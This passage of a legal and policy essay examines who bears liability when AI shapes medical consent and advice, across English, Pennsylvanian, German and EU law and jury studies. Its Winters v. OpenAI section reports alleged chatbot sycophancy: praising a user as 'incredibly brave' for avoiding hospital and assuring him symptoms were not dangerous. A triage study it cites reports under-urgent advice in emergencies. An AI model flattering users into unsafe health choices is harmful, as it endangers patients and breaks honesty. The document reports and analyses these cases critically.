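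A newer California bill, AB 1979, would put more of the burden on organisations. Under the July 2026 version, which the Medical Board analysed, hospitals and clinics would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They could not let AI alone perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the board took a neutral position. Epic opposed it, and the California Hospital Association and Kaiser Permanente opposed it unless it was amended.

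The bill would still allow AI to help patients "find information at their request". A consent app arguably does this when Jane asks about her periods. But if the app is supposed to make sure she has heard about every material risk, its job is closer to a clinician's. A reviewer given ten minutes to review 40 transcripts could use the proposed duty to argue that the hospital had not left room for independent judgement.

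### Software as a product in the European Union

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives patients a more direct claim against developers than *Sampson* did. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces left doubt about whether software was a product, but the new one expressly includes software, and its preamble mentions AI systems.

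Product liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage such as a physical injury, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive makes this easier to prove when the developer holds the evidence. If Jane presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Jane shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

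Two further rules would have mattered in a case like *Sampson*. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Its liability to that person also does not shrink because someone else, such as a surgeon who missed the error, contributed to the harm.

Jane's complaint is difficult to pursue because it concerns information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps a similar limit, since under its preamble information is not a product.

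A wrong failure rate could count as either false information or a product defect. If the app displays a figure that a gynaecologist wrongly approved, the error resembles the one in the horseradish column. If the language model drops the time period from a correct figure, the software has malfunctioned. A developer will want to call every false sentence information, but a patient has the better argument for calling it a defect when the software composed the sentence, because producing such sentences is what the product does.

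When the directive was still a proposal, Solaiman and Malik (2024) objected in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* that liability rules help only after harm has occurred and may apply to few cases. They also feared that decisions about care would pass from doctors and patients to private companies. The first objection is true for Jane, who would have a claim only once her tube had ruptured. But the prospect of such claims might still lead a developer to test its app more carefully.

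A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but the EU has withdrawn it. Patients who sue a doctor or hospital for negligence therefore still depend on national law. The new product directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable there, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, and it is doubtful whether it covers downloaded software. The Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing product liability in 2025.

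### What the AI Act asks of hospitals

The EU's AI Act deals with prevention. It places duties on "deployers", which include hospitals that use an AI system, if the system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if, for example, it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. A deployer must:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them;
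- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Much of this matches the protocol described earlier, which includes a trained reviewing clinician and a safety lead who can switch the app off. The second duty is particularly useful to clinicians because if a hospital names a nurse as the overseer but gives her no time and no power to delay an operation, the hospital has failed in its own duty, regardless of what she missed.

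The developer must also design a high-risk system so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The requirement is sensible, but awareness alone may not help much, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in Pakistan.

Under the act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses the act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet bind a hospital whose consent app is high-risk because it is a medical device. An app that only explains operations may not be a medical device, in which case the duties might never apply to it.

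A breach of the act does not automatically entitle a patient to compensation. Berz explains that in Germany, a person can claim damages when someone breaks a law meant to protect people like them. If a hospital neglected an oversight duty meant to protect patients, Jane could use that breach to help establish liability, but she would still have to show that it caused her injury.

Logs kept for only six months would not help a woman who conceives four years after her operation. She would have to rely on the transcript in her medical record, which would show what the app told her but perhaps not which version was running or what sources it had used.

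### Jane's claim in England, Pennsylvania and Germany

Germany is a useful third comparison because its Civil Code regulates the consent conversation in detail and EU law applies there. The table covers the case in which, as Allen and colleagues describe, Jane's surgeon only briefly confirmed the app's information with her on the day of the operation.

| | England | Pennsylvania | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
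| Who may inform Jane | The surgeon or a suitable delegate | The surgeon or a listed practitioner | The surgeon or someone trained to perform the procedure, in person and orally |
| Role of the app | Can share the work, if the surgeon makes sure she is informed | Extra information | Extra information |
| Who must prove whether she was properly informed | Jane | Jane | The surgeon or hospital |
| Effect the right information must have had | She would have acted differently | It would have been a substantial factor in her decision | She would have faced a real dilemma |
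| Who would probably pay | The NHS trust | The surgeon or the surgeon's insurer | The hospital or surgeon, and possibly the developer |

In England, the result would depend heavily on the surgical method. If the surgeon used Filshie clips, "less than 1%" may be true even over ten years, and Jane would have to rely on the missing warning about ectopic pregnancy. If the method had a much higher failure rate, the figure was misleading and the surgeon could easily have corrected it. A brief confirmation on the day would then look like a failure to take reasonable care. An NHS trust that employed the surgeon would pay, and it could try to recover some of the money from the developer.

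In Pennsylvania, only the surgeon's brief confirmation would clearly count toward informed consent, because neither the surgeon nor a listed practitioner had explained the risks before it. Unless the confirmation covered the failure rate and ectopic pregnancy, Jane would have a strong case that nobody had properly informed her. She would need an expert witness to identify the risks and alternatives. She would not have to prove that she would have refused the operation, only that the missing information would have been a substantial factor in her decision. Jane could show that the surgeon used the app wrongly more easily in Pennsylvania than in the other two systems, but holding the hospital liable for choosing the app might be hardest there.

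Germany's Civil Code requires an oral explanation, given early enough for the patient to think it over. Written material can only supplement it. A typed conversation with an app, followed by a few words on the day of the operation, would almost certainly not meet this requirement. The surgeon or hospital would have to prove that Jane had received a proper explanation, and the transcript would not be enough. They could still argue that she would have agreed to the operation anyway. Jane would then have to make it plausible that the full facts would have left her genuinely torn, and her message about not being sure would help.

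If the app reached the market after 9 December 2026, she could also sue its developer under Germany's version of the new directive. She would have to persuade the court that the bare "less than 1%" was a defect in the software and not just wrong information. If she succeeded, the developer would owe her compensation even though her surgeon should have caught the mistake, and the developer and surgeon could settle between themselves how much each pays.

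## How patients and jurors assign blame

If Jane sued in Pennsylvania, a jury could decide whether her surgeon had told her enough, as one did in *Shinal*. Jurors have their own ideas about what a doctor should do with a machine's output, and so do patients, who decide whether to complain and about whom. Researchers study these ideas by giving people invented cases of harm and changing one detail at a time, such as who spoke to the patient or whether the AI's output matched the doctor's judgment.

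### One conversation, three speakers

In November 2024, Allen and colleagues tested how the British public would react to Consent-GPT, the app they had proposed. Their final sample of 376 UK adults read about Robin, who needs keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder. Everyone read the same consent conversation, written by GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that Robin had spoken to the treating surgeon (124 people), a junior doctor (131) or Consent-GPT (121). In every version, the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating.

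Participants answered on sliding scales from 0 to 100. The validity score is the average of their answers on whether Robin's consent was meaningful, whether it was sufficient, and whether the surgeon had proper permission to operate. In the table, a score of 55 or more counts as agreement.

| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
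| Strongly agreed | 86.3% | 88.5% | 62.8% |
| Would be satisfied in Robin's place | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| Median support for suing, risk mentioned | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Median support for suing, risk not mentioned | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most participants thought Robin's consent through the app was valid, but far fewer would have been happy with it, and 35.5% said they would be dissatisfied. The app did worse than the doctors even though, in the story, Robin could use it at any time for two weeks, while the doctors had ten minutes on the morning of the operation. One participant thought that with a doctor in the room, Robin might have picked up on body language and asked more questions. Participants also trusted their doctors far more than specialised medical AI to give accurate advice (8.4 versus 4.1 on a ten-point scale).

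The questions about suing concerned a known complication that occurred even though the surgeon had operated carefully. Each participant considered one version in which Robin had heard about the complication beforehand and one in which Robin had not. Failing to mention it raised median support for suing by 61 points for both the app and the junior doctor, and by 65 for the surgeon.

Allen and colleagues found no sign that failing to mention a risk changed support for suing by a different amount when Consent-GPT was responsible than when a person was (p = 0.955 for the interaction). The omission would have raised support more for the app if people thought a computer had no excuse for omitting a risk, and less if they expected less of a computer. Support for suing was somewhat higher with Consent-GPT whether or not it had mentioned the risk.

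This suggests that a hospital's use of an app would not lower the public's expectations about disclosure. The hospital might also face slightly more hostility when the app had warned the patient. The study could have missed a small difference in the standards people apply to apps and doctors, because the researchers planned the sample to detect small-to-medium effects. Participants also saw both versions of the complication, which may have drawn their attention to the missing warning and away from who should have given it.

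The study cannot show whether people blame the physician, because the researchers asked only whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital. A participant who blamed the surgeon for a careless check could give the same answer as one who blamed managers for buying the app. Some participants in the Consent-GPT group blamed the hospital in their comments, and one wrote that "the hospital are at fault for using this technique". But the researchers looked at the comments only informally, and other participants thought patients should know that operations can go wrong.

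### Radiologists and mock juries

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked only about the doctor. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, members of the public judged one of two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that participants saw one of five versions, which differed only in what they learned about AI. The table shows how often they sided with the patient, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

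| What participants learned | Brain bleed (652 people) | Lung cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the brain bleed in every version of the case. Jurors found against the radiologist about 17 percentage points more often when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. This may be fair, because a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look carefully. When the AI had also missed the bleed, jurors found against the radiologist 50.0% of the time, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

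Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist, though less in the cancer case. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and are more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they learn that it isn't. But the 50% false-alarm rate is an odd defence, because it means that a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Jurors seem to have concluded instead that disagreeing with the AI was understandable.

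In a later study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team tested whether people blame a radiologist less for reading the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people judged the brain bleed case. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result, 53% did, close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

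The radiologist in this story missed the bleed both times, so jurors gave credit for effort. The law does too, because it requires reasonable care, not success. A surgeon using a consent app could make a similar effort by listing the risks that matter for Jane before opening her transcript, then comparing the list with the transcript. The comparison might also reveal that the app never mentioned ectopic pregnancy.

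Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors may not have time to check everything twice. Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. The equivalent in consent would be reciting every conceivable complication. That might look thorough to a jury, but Jane could find it harder to pick out the failure rate, and under *Montgomery* a mass of technical facts does not count as a proper dialogue.

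### Accepting and rejecting advice

The radiology experiments show how people judge a doctor who ignores a correct warning. In Jane's case, by contrast, the app is wrong and the surgeon doesn't correct it. Some experiments on cancer treatment are closer to her case, because they involve doctors who followed bad advice.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

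Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.09 and those who rejected it scored 4.55. Participants therefore cared about both whether doctors gave the standard treatment and whether they followed the AI. They were relatively forgiving of doctors who followed it, even though the advice these doctors accepted had turned out to be wrong for the patient.

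Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and found the same broad pattern (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. When the AI advised the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting its advice now scored about the same, at 5.16 and 5.03.

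They also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Both groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. The physicians were more lenient overall, and they rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. Deference to AI is therefore not limited to laypeople. However, these physicians worked at academic hospitals and may differ from the experts whom courts appoint.

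If this carries over to consent, Jane's surgeon might seem fairly reasonable for repeating the app's "less than 1%". A surgeon who replaced it with another figure that later proved wrong might look worse. That would discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the app, which they must be willing to do to protect patients from its mistakes.

### Why people look to the doctor

In surveys, patients often name the clinician as responsible for an error. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, more than 80% of participants said the mental health professional would be responsible for a medical error made with the help of AI. They could also choose the company, the hospital or clinic, the government agency that approved the program, or nobody.

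The same people answered differently when asked who should make sure the program was safe. Of the 500 participants, 45.8% chose the company, 27% the professional and 14.6% the health system. The answers are compatible, since a person can expect the company to build a safe product and the clinician to make a sound decision with it. The wording may also have influenced the first result, because the survey described the clinician as the professional "who made the decision".

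Interviews and surveys about prostate cancer suggest another reason. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted a clearly identifiable human to make the decision. Physicians agreed that they remained accountable, even though they did not fully control how the AI was built or how it worked. A patient can question a doctor in person but may not know which company wrote the software.

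Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors gave a related explanation in a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* Viewpoint, which interprets other people's research. They argued that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see doctors as controlling how the technology is used. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they cited research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than health care organisations, AI vendors or regulators.

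Myers and his co-authors think this places an almost superhuman burden on doctors, who can go wrong by following the system's advice or rejecting it. They want hospitals to give doctors checklists for evaluating AI output, track how patients fare, and tell doctors when the system has proved reliable. Simulation training would let doctors practise without putting patients at risk.

Whether the shift is undue depends on how much control the doctor had. The GPs who used QRISK2 seemed to control the risk score because they discussed it with patients, but they could not see that the software had left out a diagnosis. Jane's surgeon could look up the failure rate and ask her what she had understood. A juror who assumed that doctors control the technology would be wrong about the GPs but largely right about the surgeon.

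The public blames hospitals as well as doctors. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which hospitals attracted more blame after harm involving AI, unless clinicians visibly engaged with the system's output. A hospital could therefore protect its reputation by showing that a doctor had reviewed the transcript, even if it had given the doctor too little time to review it properly. This resembles the worry that clinicians become liability sinks, except that here the hospital avoids criticism rather than damages.

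Dina and colleagues also write that researchers have hardly measured how the public redistributes responsibility as AI becomes more autonomous. They plan to ask about 300 Romanian adults to rate separately how much responsibility lies with the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty. Each person will judge four systems, from one that analyses scans to one that plans facial surgery almost by itself. The uncertainty rating could be revealing because it lets people attribute a bad outcome to bad luck instead of having to choose among possible culprits.

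### When blame can go elsewhere

How much people blame one party can depend on who else they could blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments, none of them medical, in which participants rated the human user's part in the harm lower when the story also included a developer. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Bernstein's participants judged only the radiologist, and they might have judged the radiologist less harshly if they could also have found against the hospital or the software company.

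In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to divide fault by percentage among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The cases included a weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript, but none involved treatment by a clinician. Among participants who passed the researchers' checks, 36% gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case.

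The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the blame again without it. One participant had originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company would have had 55% if it had taken over the AI's share.

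This was an extreme example, but in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. Much of this could be rescaling, because when one party is removed, the other percentages have to grow to add up to 100. In 27% of the answers, however, the victim or user ended up with a larger share than rescaling would explain.

In the US, a victim's share of the fault reduces the damages they can recover. Under the rule most generous to victims, someone with 10% of the fault in a $100,000 case can recover $90,000, and someone with 25% can recover $75,000. Under the strictest rule, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

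Jurors could shift blame to Jane because she typed the questions, even though she was the person harmed. A juror who blamed the app, and then learned that it could not be at fault, might decide that she should have asked about ectopic pregnancy. That would be a bad argument under *Montgomery*, but it might still persuade a jury elsewhere.

### From missed diagnoses to misinformed patients

The radiology percentages cannot be applied directly to Jane's surgeon. Jurors judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. Jane's app and her surgeon both left out the same risk, which is more like the version in which the AI also missed the bleed. In that version, jurors treated the radiologist about the same as if there had been no AI. Jurors would probably give Jane's surgeon little protection for relying on the app, but no extra penalty either.

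That would change if the app had correctly told Jane that her risk of pregnancy was 1.85% over ten years, and the surgeon had reassured her that it was practically zero. The transcript would then be a record of a correct warning that a doctor dismissed, much like the AI's alarm on the scan.

Hindsight may affect the two kinds of case differently. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it for themselves and struggle to excuse the specialist who missed it. A missing sentence in a transcript is less striking than a white patch on a scan. But after Jane's tube has ruptured, ectopic pregnancy will seem an obvious risk to mention, and jurors may forget how many other complications the surgeon had to consider.

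Causation is also simpler in these experiments than in a real trial. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to accept that the doctor's decision had harmed the patient. In a consent case, much of the trial may concern what the patient would have decided if properly informed. Real jurors would also hear experts from both sides and have to agree on a verdict.

The results matter most in the United States, because English judges almost always decide negligence claims without a jury and German courts have no civil juries. Most American malpractice claims settle, but Tobia and colleagues note that the verdict the parties expect influences what they settle for. A hospital's lawyers might therefore offer Jane more if they thought a jury would dislike the app.

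The survey about Robin is the closest match in subject to Jane's case, since Robin was not told about the risk of a complication. But Jane also received a figure that was incomplete and possibly false, and people might be angrier about false reassurance than about silence. None of these experiments asked participants to divide blame for misinforming a patient among the surgeon, the hospital and the developer.

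### What people believe and who ought to answer

Even a perfect survey would not settle who should be held responsible for the error. When a radiologist overlooked an AI's alarm about a brain bleed, jurors found against the radiologist in 72.9% of verdicts. That fell to 48.8% when jurors knew how often such alarms were false, although the radiologist's conduct was the same. Either many people in the first group judged the doctor too harshly because they lacked a relevant fact, or many in the second gave that fact too much weight.

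Popular ideas about consent also differ from professional standards. Nearly everyone in the surgeon group accepted Robin's consent as valid after a ten-minute talk on the morning of the operation, although under professional guidance these discussions should begin well in advance. Allen and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople cared more about a person's capacity to decide than about how well informed the decision was. On that view, Jane's consent could be valid even though she had the wrong failure rate. She has a legal right to the correct rate, whether or not most people would object to its absence.

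*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) bases responsibility on duties instead of opinions. It holds designers responsible for how an AI system performs and treating physicians responsible for acting on its output. Blame for harm then depends on whether any of them failed in these duties, and sometimes nobody did. Jurors who have just read about a death may find that hard to accept, but their discomfort is not evidence that someone was careless.

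Patients' expectations can still create obligations. If a hospital tells a patient that her surgeon stands behind everything the app says, she may reasonably rely on that and ask fewer questions. The surgeon and the hospital then owe her an explanation when the app is wrong, because they invited her trust. The hospital should not promise that the surgeon stands behind figures the surgeon cannot check.

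## When no clinician is part of the exchange

When a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot about a symptom, usually no surgeon or hospital is responsible for the answer. No doctor has delegated the conversation, and no clinician will read the transcript. Jane's surgeon was responsible largely because a surgeon must make sure the patient is informed before operating. When no surgeon has that duty, someone else must be responsible for a wrong statement about risk, or the patient will bear the harm alone.

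### Winters v. OpenAI

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives his account. Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In June 2024 he began using ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT advised him to consult a health care provider. According to the complaint, the chatbot stopped giving such advice as he came to rely on it, and by March 2025 it was giving him dosages for supplements.

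In early June 2025 Winters had two dizzy spells, the second while he was preaching. Emergency staff examined him and told him his condition appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and assured him he was right to stay in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". It also suggested that his condition would count as serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes.

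On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous", Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. He survived but needed intensive care and then rehabilitation.

Winters's hospital doctors concluded that the embolism had developed because he moved so little, but they also thought that smaller, earlier clots might have caused his dizziness. If weeks in the recliner produced the clots, ChatGPT's advice helped cause the illness. If he already had clots in early June, the advice delayed the diagnosis, and he would have to show that a doctor would have found them in time. OpenAI could point out that the emergency staff had thought him stable, and that dizziness might have kept him in his chair whatever ChatGPT told him.

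The complaint contains eight claims. Four are product claims, in which Winters argues that GPT-4o had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers, each under both negligence and strict liability. In the others, he accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, of unfair business practices and of violating his privacy by manipulating his thinking. He also accuses Altman of taking over the safety work before GPT-4o's launch and cutting it short.

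In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Winters's lawyers blame features that made ChatGPT feel like a trusted companion, such as its memory of earlier chats and its tendency to agree with users. They argue a safer design was possible because OpenAI's software already refused other requests, such as those for copyrighted song lyrics. An ordinary user probably expects a chatbot to be wrong sometimes, but probably doesn't expect it to praise him for staying away from hospital.

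The licensing claim is more unusual. A California court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the statute exists to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. The defendant must then prove it took due care. Winters relies on the ban on practising medicine without a licence and on a newer law against AI systems that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional. The newer law took effect around 1 January 2026, almost six months after his embolism, so it will be hard to apply to his conversations.

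OpenAI has publicly replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. The company added that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification. In an Illinois case about the unlicensed practice of law, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool that predicts likely outputs, not a person, according to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could make the same argument against the medical claim, since the statute Winters relies on forbids any "person" to practise medicine without a licence. But that argument could weaken OpenAI's defence to the product claims, because a company that makes a tool looks much like a manufacturer.

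OpenAI can also point to a label that told users ChatGPT could make mistakes and that they should check important information. In *Sampson*, the licence helped the developer because it left medical decisions to the clinic's doctors. Winters had no doctor in the conversation, so the label left the checking to a sick man who was asking because he did not know the answer. According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its policies in October 2025 to forbid users from seeking personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. Yet the company also invites people to upload their medical records to ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026.

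Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, said that ChatGPT acted "like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility" (Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*). Besides damages, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to make its software refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment and end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help, and to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. A complete refusal would have prevented the wrong diagnosis, but it could also stop a chatbot from telling the next person with the same symptoms to go to hospital.

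The case has joined the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group of suits, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that one San Francisco court will handle the suits together because they raise common questions of law and fact. Winters's account is so far only alleged. When he sued, The Next Web noted that courts had not yet decided whether such a chatbot is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that people misuse.

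More legal claims over medical advice have followed. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their approach resembles the fraud claim against HeartWise, which survived when the negligence claim failed.

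### How often chatbots understate urgent risks

Two studies published in 2026 suggest the problem extends beyond one man's conversations. In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product that Winters wants the court to suspend. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. In 51.6% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, according to ArentFox Schiff. Its crisis message did not appear in 10 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts.

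The 960 responses are variations on 60 cases, so they carry less information than responses about 960 separate patients would. The 51.6% figure covers only emergencies, which probably make up a small part of the health questions people ask. ChatGPT Health did not exist when Winters fell ill, so the study supports his demand to suspend ChatGPT Health more than his account of how GPT-4o affected him.

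The other study, a randomised trial from the Oxford Internet Institute, had more than 1,200 participants. People who used a chatbot to work through a medical scenario chose the right course of action less than half the time, and did no better than people who used a Google search. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full details directly, the chatbots diagnosed 94% of the cases correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone can name an illness correctly and still misjudge how soon the patient needs help, but they suggest that much of the error arises in the conversation. ArentFox Schiff explains that users left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them.

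A developer has more control over these omissions than the users it might blame. Patients often cannot tell which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask, and a developer can train a chatbot to ask too. Winters's case is different because he gave ChatGPT a great deal of information, including blood pressure readings, laboratory results and X-rays. If his account is right, the chatbot failed to recognise what the details could mean and kept reassuring him for weeks. Tests built on short written cases would not detect that failure.

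Newer models may do better. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported 71% fewer factual problems in the model's health answers, based on reviews by more than 260 physicians. But an answer with no false statements can still advise someone to wait two days when they should go to hospital immediately.

### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's pilot of AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah goes further than a chatbot that gives advice, because the system helps patients obtain medicine. The company has malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson told Tanner this might be a sign that more developers expect to share liability, particularly for partly autonomous systems.

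A renewal raises a different problem from Winters's conversations because a clinician originally chose the drug. Suppose a doctor prescribes lisinopril for a woman's high blood pressure. She later becomes pregnant, and an automated system renews the prescription without a clinician's approval. Lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, but the doctor prescribed it properly and may not know about the pregnancy or the renewal. It would be hard to hold the doctor responsible merely because their name was on the first prescription.

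Who should be held responsible depends on the rules the system works under. If a named physician must approve each renewal, that physician is in much the same position as Jane's surgeon and also needs enough time. A physician who only reviews a sample of renewals afterwards can be responsible for missing a pattern of errors, but not for failing to stop this particular error.

Responsibility depends just as much on the rules for handing patients over to a physician. If the rules require a handover whenever a patient reports a pregnancy, and the software renews the drug anyway, the developer is at fault. If the rules never require the system to ask about pregnancy, whoever wrote and approved them shares the blame, which could include the state in a state pilot.

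Malpractice insurance makes it more likely that someone can pay the woman, but she may still have to prove negligence. A policy for professional mistakes may also exclude software defects. ArentFox Schiff advises health organisations to confirm that their professional, general and technology policies cover product-liability claims involving AI. For Utah's idea of shared liability to work, the law would have to specify which parties are liable and whether the woman can recover everything from one of them or must pursue each separately.

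### When a patient brings a chatbot's advice to a doctor

Many patients who consult a chatbot at home later see a doctor, who then has to deal with advice the doctor never requested. In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) propose that clinicians should not answer for the internal logic, design or failures of a system they did not develop, deploy, control or audit. Under their proposal, though, once a patient presents the advice during care and it materially influences a decision, the clinician may have a duty to check it, and to check more carefully where the possible harm is greater.

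In one example, a patient with chronic kidney disease reports that a chatbot recommended frequent use of over-the-counter anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. The doctor is not responsible for the chatbot's reasoning but should check the patient's kidney function and medicines, explain the danger, record why they rejected or changed the advice, and offer a safer alternative.

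Xie and colleagues would sort advice by risk so that doctors do not have to document every mention of a chatbot:

| Advice the patient brings | Example | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | A plan for better sleep | Discusses it in the ordinary way |
| Disease, medicines, diagnosis or monitoring | Frequent use of a painkiller | Checks it, then records the claim, the reason for accepting or rejecting it, and the agreed plan |
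| Safety-critical | Possible heart symptoms or suicidal thoughts | Escalates immediately |

Patients could supply a screenshot with the date and, if visible, the name of the system. A doctor who cannot tell where a conclusion came from should treat it as the patient's report and not as independent evidence. For example, a chatbot might conclude that a patient's blood pressure is getting worse when the readings came from a wristwatch or covered only a few days.

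Xie and colleagues do not think a doctor who documents such a check takes on liability for the chatbot. The record shows that the doctor considered the advice and had reasons for their response. A doctor who ignores a clearly dangerous claim, or relies on it without checking, may face greater legal risk. This seems fair, because a doctor who learns that a patient with kidney disease is taking harmful painkillers should act whether the idea came from a chatbot or a neighbour.

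Nobody has yet tested whether the proposal makes care safer or how much time it takes. A screenshot may also leave out most of the conversation. Winters received several hundred messages of personalised medical advice, more than any doctor could read in an appointment. The doctor would have to find the one or two beliefs Winters was acting on, such as the belief that he should stay in his recliner.

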